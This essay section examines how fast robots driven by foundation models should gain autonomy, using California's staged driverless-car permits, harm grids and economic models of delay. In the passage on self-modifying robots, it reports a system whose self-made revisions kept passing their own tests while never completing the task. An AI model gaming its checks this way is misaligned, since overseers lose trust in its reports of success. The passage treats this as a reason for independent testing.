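Robot makers can borrow some of these measures. Before a robot lifts a vase, it can rehearse the lift in simulation, ask for approval and wait for an answer. A spare glass can usually replace a broken one, but there is no spare for an heirloom or a finger. The pauses and previews also all come before contact. Once a robot has let go of a glass, nobody can hold it back while they reconsider, as they can with an email in an outbox.

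How much freedom an agent should have therefore depends more on what it can access than on whether it controls a body. A coding agent in a version-controlled folder can experiment almost without limit. An agent that can read patients' records and send messages needs closer supervision than a light robot folding towels, because one wrong message can do permanent harm, while the robot's worst likely mistake is a crumpled towel. Most remedies for software errors are unavailable when a robot injures someone. Replit could begin protecting its customers' databases within days and restore the one its agent had deleted, but the maker of a robot that has crushed a finger can only protect other people from the same injury.

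## California's staged permits for driverless vehicles, and how fast robots should gain autonomy

A regulator cannot reverse an injury, but it can limit how many machines operate on their own before anyone knows how often they injure people. California does this with driverless cars. A company must test its cars with a driver on board, and then without one, before opening them to the public. Robots run by foundation models could gain autonomy in similar stages. How quickly they should gain it depends on what people can learn from each stage and what they lose by waiting.

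### Three permits and the evidence for each

California's rules for testing with a driver took effect in September 2014, and rules for driverless testing and public use followed in April 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). On 28 April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, adopted a comprehensive revision of the rules. The table draws on the summary in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and on the regulations.

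| | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | A trained test driver | Empty | Empty, or a user ready to take over |
| Evidence for a car | Tests under controlled conditions; a safety case | 50,000 test miles with a driver; a fuller safety case | 50,000 driverless test miles if the seat will be empty; a safety case; a year of safety data |
| Paying passengers | No | No | Yes, with a further state permit |
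| Length of permit | Two years | Two years | No expiry date |

California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires every permit application to include a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case must cover the hazards the company expects, the planned fleet size and how the company investigates incidents. For the driverless stages, the company must also state the average and longest delays on the connection to its remote staff. Before any test on a public road, the company must test the cars under controlled conditions that resemble each *operational design domain*, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it built them for. It must also show that it can pay $5 million in damages.

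To open its cars to the public, the company must report their crashes and hard braking over the past year. For driverless cars, it must also report each time one got stuck in a traffic lane and somebody had to move it. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires heavy lorries to drive 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without, part of which may take place in other states. This is ten times the mileage required for cars, whose crashes are likely to do less damage.

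The 50,000 miles required for cars are too few to measure injury risk well. At the rate Waymo uses as its benchmark, human drivers would average about 0.19 injury crashes over that distance. A car ten times as dangerous would average about 1.9, and would still have a 15 percent chance of finishing with none. In autumn 2025, Waymo's fleet drove 50,000 miles about every four hours. The requirement can expose frequent errors, but the DMV has to rely on the safety case for rare and severe ones. It may consult outside experts about the case but is not required to.

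The DMV approves deployment if the tests convince it that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". Cruise's car exacerbated an injury in 2023 when it dragged a pedestrian. The regulations don't define "unreasonable", so the department judges which risks are unreasonable.

California requires each deployed car to have a recorder that keeps at least the 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision. The dragging in the Cruise crash came after the collision, so this minimum would not cover it. A rule for robots should require recordings of the aftermath too.

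The revision also requires companies to keep reporting data after they get the final permit. Under the older rules, a company with a commercial deployment permit did not have to report crashes to the state, according to SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency. Companies now report collisions, mileage, system failures and stuck cars, although the exact requirements depend on the permit.

### Restricting a fleet before the investigation ends

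California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023. The revised rules, set out in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*, also allow the department to take milder measures. It can reduce the number of cars on the road each day, restrict the areas, types of road, weather or hours in which they drive, or require a person in the car again. For example, it could ban the cars from freeways.

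California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) normally gives 30 days' notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a permit. It can act at once if a company has misrepresented safety information, deployed undisclosed functions, or created an "imminent hazard". California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the testing rules, explained that term as a substantial likelihood of severe injury unless operations stop or shrink before an investigation can finish. The company can demand a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but an immediate order stays in force until the company satisfies the department that it has dealt with the problem.

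This order of events makes sense when the possible harm is permanent. If the DMV restricts a safe fleet by mistake, the company loses some weeks of revenue and can then resume, whereas somebody may lose a leg if a dangerous fleet stays on the road while lawyers argue.

The DMV can also order an immediate suspension when the driving system is under an open federal recall. The suspension covers only the recalled cars, but Waymo's software recalls have covered whole generations of its fleet. A company that files a recall before it has a remedy, as Waymo did over flooded roads, therefore risks suspension for reporting early. The DMV does not have to use this power, and it would be wise to spare companies that have already restricted their own cars.

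A company needs new approval to enter new areas or types of road, change its operating hours, raise the top speed by more than 15 mph, add a vehicle model or lift a restriction. For cars, this approval requires another 25,000 test miles. Software updates are not on the list. An update like the one that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses could therefore reach the whole fleet without new approval, as long as the cars kept to the same roads and hours. Leaving updates off the list is defensible for cars, because approving each one in advance would delay urgent fixes, but it would be a serious gap for a robot whose abilities come almost entirely from its model.

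### An equivalent for robots with foundation models

California can require a permit because the cars use public roads. A robot in a private kitchen does not, so a government would probably have to regulate its sale. Enforcement would also be harder. Since July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic rule have been able to send its manufacturer a notice, which the company must answer within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Police would not normally see a robot's errors in a home, so a regulator would depend on owners' complaints and manufacturers' logs, and the most useful logs would contain video of people's homes.

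Most of the rules still have a plausible counterpart.

| California's rule for cars | Possible rule for a home robot |
|---|---|
| Tests under controlled conditions first | Trials with dummies, cold water and plastic dishes |
| A trained test driver | A trained person in the room who can stop the robot |
| Test miles throughout the intended domain | Repetitions of each hazardous action in homes like the customers' |
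| Cars that cannot drive themselves outside their domain | Limits on force, reach and heat that the model cannot override |
| New approval for new roads and higher speeds | New approval for a new kind of action, body or foundation model |
| Remote staff who answer emergency calls within 30 seconds | The same, with the ability to make the robot release a person |

The operating domain is the hardest part of California's permit system to apply to robots. A car's domain is a list of roads, speeds and weather conditions. A general-purpose robot accepts any request its owner can put into words, so its domain has to list what it may hold, how hot or heavy those objects may be, and who may be within reach. Software outside the model, or preferably hardware, must enforce these limits, because models refuse dangerous requests less often when they control a robot.

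Some robots also change without any update from the manufacturer, because the model writes new programs and keeps them. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a study in which a system got worse when it accepted every revision it proposed, but improved on unseen tasks when a revision first had to beat the existing version. In another study, a system went through 123 rounds of changes that kept passing their tests, yet it never completed the target task. A permit should therefore specify which changes a robot may adopt by itself, and a test the robot wrote for its own revision should count for little.

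Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 include parts of such a scheme. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) call for mandatory testing and certification of AI systems that act in the physical world. They also want clearer rules on who pays for harm, more safety research, and industry standards that apply until legislation arrives. They think the rules for industrial robots and driverless cars do not cover highly autonomous machines that keep learning. But they warn governments against adding laws carelessly, because the EU's AI Act and its machinery rules already overlap in confusing ways.

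Certification and liability suit different kinds of harm. A manufacturer that must pay for every dish its robots break has good reason to limit breakages, even without an inspector. But money does much less for someone who has lost a finger, and a start-up may go bankrupt before it pays, so the risk of serious injury justifies certifying robots before they are sold.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes that a robot should favour reversible actions or look again when it is unsure, and that its actions should pass through safety checks and permissions the model cannot bypass. It also proposes that developers confirm results in live tests, have an independent checker judge success, and report how much human help the robot received. Waghmare and Sufi's classes would add a request for approval before actions that are hard to reverse. ISO's planned standard for robots that balance actively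 would cover a hazard that comes from the robot's own body. None of these proposals includes the main feature of California's system, a fixed series of stages in which evidence from one level of autonomy is required before moving to the next.

### The ladder of delegable work

The scale in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* could define the stages by which robots gain autonomy. It ranks robots by how much responsibility they can reliably handle alone, regardless of their body or design.

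| Level | What the robot does alone | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, primitive | Carries out one skill and checks the result | Picking up a cup | Robots do this in unstructured places |
| L2, task | Combines skills until a whole task is done | Making and serving coffee | Sunday Robotics reports 99.1% success at folding laundry in unfamiliar homes |
| L3, workflow | Coordinates tasks that depend on one another | Preparing breakfast for four | An hour of laundry-room work, reported by one company |
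| L4, role | Keeps up a responsibility until it expires or somebody withdraws it | Managing breakfast every day around the household's habits | None in an unstructured place without human repair |

Each level includes those below it. Anyone claiming that a robot has reached a level should also state the space, duration and complexity of the work, since making breakfast in one familiar kitchen is easier than making it across a hotel. The figures in the last column come from the companies. An automated materials laboratory ran for 17 days, but in a structured setting, and researchers later disputed whether the materials it produced were new.

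Errors accumulate as a robot gains autonomy. If it completes 99.1 percent of its tasks and failures are independent, it finishes a 20-task workflow without a failure about 83 percent of the time. At 20 tasks a day, it fails five or six times a month. The owner of a laundry robot will hardly mind that rate if the only harm is crumpled shirts.

The ladder ranks tasks by how much a person delegates to the robot, not by how much harm an error can do. Pouring boiling water is a primitive, the lowest level, yet it can scar somebody for life, whereas a typical error in folding the household's laundry every week, which is a role, the highest level, wastes a minute. A regulator who approved robots level by level would therefore allow the more dangerous task first. The level still matters for safety because people check less often at higher levels, so an unnoticed error lasts longer.

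### Setting autonomy by severity and recoverability

A better rule would consider how bad a plausible error is and whether anyone can correct it. The grid applies this rule to four household actions. Its entries are illustrative judgements that no experiment has tested.

| | Somebody can put the error right | Nobody can put the error right |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor harm** | *Folding towels.* The robot works alone, even as a standing role. | *Throwing out leftovers.* The robot works alone, but keeps the food in a chilled box until evening so that the owner can object. |
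| **Grave harm** | *Tidying away a walking frame.* The robot asks first, and checks that the frame is within its user's reach. | *Pouring boiling water.* A person supervises, or the robot pours only when nobody is within reach. |

Moving the walking frame is worse than moving a towel, even though the robot can bring either back in seconds, because the frame's owner may fall in the meantime. Recoverability is therefore not enough to judge an error by. If we looked only at severity, we would miss the easy remedy for the leftovers, which is to delay the irreversible step. In the last box, neither a delay nor an apology helps, so the robot has to be restricted before it acts.

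The entries change with the circumstances. Boiling water spilt in an empty kitchen only leaves a puddle, and a robot that carries the water in a sealed, insulated jug is much less likely to scald anybody. A developer can therefore earn a robot more freedom by changing its equipment as well as by improving its model.

An action's treatment should also change as evidence accumulates. Suppose a regulator accepts one scald per million pours. By the rule of three, the developer needs 3 million pours without a scald, which 10,000 homes making three pours a day would reach in 100 days. Much of the testing can use cold water, because the robot's aim and grip are nearly the same and a spill only has to be wiped up. But cold water makes no steam, and people behave differently around it, so the final tests have to use hot water under supervision.

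### The value of waiting

Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1970s. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, writing about the development of natural areas, and Claude Henry, working separately, showed that whoever makes an irreversible decision loses something easily overlooked, the chance to decide later with better information. A project can therefore be worth postponing even if its expected value is positive.

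Two periods are enough to show how this works. Suppose that a deployment of robots earns *b* per period. With probability *π* the robots turn out to be harmful, which costs *c* per period, and *c* is larger than *b*. After one period everybody learns the truth, whether or not the company has deployed. A company that deploys now expects *b* − *πc* in the first period. It then withdraws the robots if they are harmful and keeps them if they are not, which is worth (1 − *π*)*b* in the second. A company that waits earns nothing at first and the same (1 − *π*)*b* later. Deploying now is therefore better if

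*b* > *πc*

This assumes that the harm stops when the robots do. Now suppose that the first period's victims have lasting injuries, which cost *c* again in the second period even after a withdrawal. The expected cost of going first doubles, and deploying now is better only if

*b* > 2*πc*

In the table, *b* is 10, *c* is 80 and *π* is 10 percent.

| Situation | Expected value of deploying now | Expected value of waiting | Better choice |
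|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal ends the harm | 11 | 9 | Deploy |
| The harm lasts into the second period | 3 | 9 | Wait |
| The harm lasts, and only deployment reveals the truth | 3 | 2 | Deploy |

The second row illustrates Arrow, Fisher and Henry's point. Deployment is worth 3, so a company that compared it only with doing nothing would deploy and miss the 6 it could have gained by waiting.

The third row shows that the argument for waiting fails if nobody learns anything from testing during the delay. The company then faces the same gamble a period later, with less time left to benefit from it.

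Suppose a company can learn whether its robots are dangerous only by deploying them, but deploying 1 percent of them is enough. The company then bears 1 percent of the first period's risk and still makes an informed decision about the rest. The expected value is 8.94, almost as much as if the company could learn the answer by waiting, without deploying any robots. This is the best argument for staged permits, but it depends on a few robots being enough to expose the danger in reasonable time. As with staged software releases, a small trial will do this for frequent errors but not for rare ones.

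### The cost of delay

Delay can also kill people. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing automated cars on US roads once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all of the futures modelled, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

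As a rough calculation, suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year. If cars that are 10 percent safer took over half of the driving, they would prevent 2,000 deaths a year. Waiting ten years for a better car would then lead to 20,000 more deaths. Developers also learn from early cars, which may bring the better car sooner.

In the two-period example, such deaths change the condition for deploying. The benefit *b* now consists of people who survive, and they are still alive in the second period. If the benefit of the first period lasts as long as the harm, both double, and the condition becomes

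2*b* > 2*πc*, or *b* > *πc*

The extra caution disappears because both choices have irreversible consequences. With the numbers above, deploying now would be worth 13 and waiting still 9.

Kalra and Groves's conclusion depends on the cars being somewhat safer than people from the start. If nobody can tell whether a new car is 10 percent safer or 10 percent more dangerous, early admission may cause 2,000 more deaths a year until somebody finds out. The conclusion also depends on the public tolerating crashes. A few gruesome ones could lead a government to ban the technology for years, and then a cautious start would have saved more lives. It is hard to judge how likely that is. The Cruise crash ended that company's service, but Waymo's continued to grow.

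| Question | Waymo's robotaxi | A general-purpose home robot |
|---|---|---|
| What does it replace? | Human driving, which kills people | Mostly chores, which cost time |
| How much do people know about its injury rate? | A great deal, from 271 million miles | Very little |
| Can tests without customers reveal the danger? | Partly | For many actions, with substitutes and dummies |
| Can the company release the safe part first? | Partly, for instance by avoiding freeways | Largely, for instance laundry before cooking |

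The answers support letting Waymo keep expanding, provided that regulators can restrict its cars quickly. Its record shows far fewer serious injuries than human driving, so each month of delay probably leads to injuries that its cars would have prevented.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to a robot that cooks. If its owner has to wait another year for it, she does the cooking herself. That is a real loss, and a large one across millions of homes, but it ends when the robot arrives, while a burned child may have scars for life. The benefit lasts one period and the harm lasts two, so the stricter condition applies. A robot that reliably prevented cooking burns would weaken this argument, but no developer has shown such a record.

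Some home robots are more like robotaxis, in that delaying them could also leave people hurt. A machine that steadies a frail man on the stairs may prevent a broken hip, and one that lifts patients may spare nurses back injuries. But these robots have to touch vulnerable people, so an error can do as much harm as the accident they are meant to prevent. They should be tested early, under close supervision, with people who agree to take part and would otherwise be at high risk.

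### How quickly a fleet may grow

Once a robot may perform an action alone, somebody has to decide how many copies may do so. A simple rule would limit the expected number of serious injuries before the manufacturer can withdraw permission. Suppose that *N* robots each work *h* hours a day, and that the manufacturer needs *T* days to notice a dangerous fault and stop the action. After *n* hours without a serious injury, the upper bound on the injury rate is about 3/*n* per hour. If the regulator tolerates at most one expected injury at that rate, then

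*N* × *h* × *T* × 3/*n* ≤ 1, so *N* ≤ *n*/(3*hT*)

The permitted fleet grows in proportion to its clean hours, and a larger fleet adds hours faster, so the limit doubles about every 2.1*T* days as long as nobody suffers a serious injury. The table assumes 100,000 clean hours at the start and robots that work eight hours a day.

| Time to notice and stop a fault | Robots permitted at first | Time until the limit doubles |
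|---|---|---|
| 1 day | About 4,200 | 2 days |
| 2 weeks | About 300 | 29 days |
| 8 weeks | About 74 | 116 days |

Under this rule, the manufacturer's reaction time determines how fast the fleet may grow. Waymo took about eight weeks to correct its cars' behaviour around school buses, and one day to restrict them after the flooded road. A company that wants to expand quickly would benefit from investing in ways to detect injuries and to disable individual actions remotely. Remote disabling must also work on robots that customers own. California already bars privately owned driverless cars from driving themselves until they have the latest safety and map updates.

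The limit of one expected injury is a value judgment, and the limit for minor errors, such as crumpled towels, would be far higher. A new foundation model, or a move from warehouses to homes, would reduce the hours that count towards *n*, so the fleet would have to start small again.
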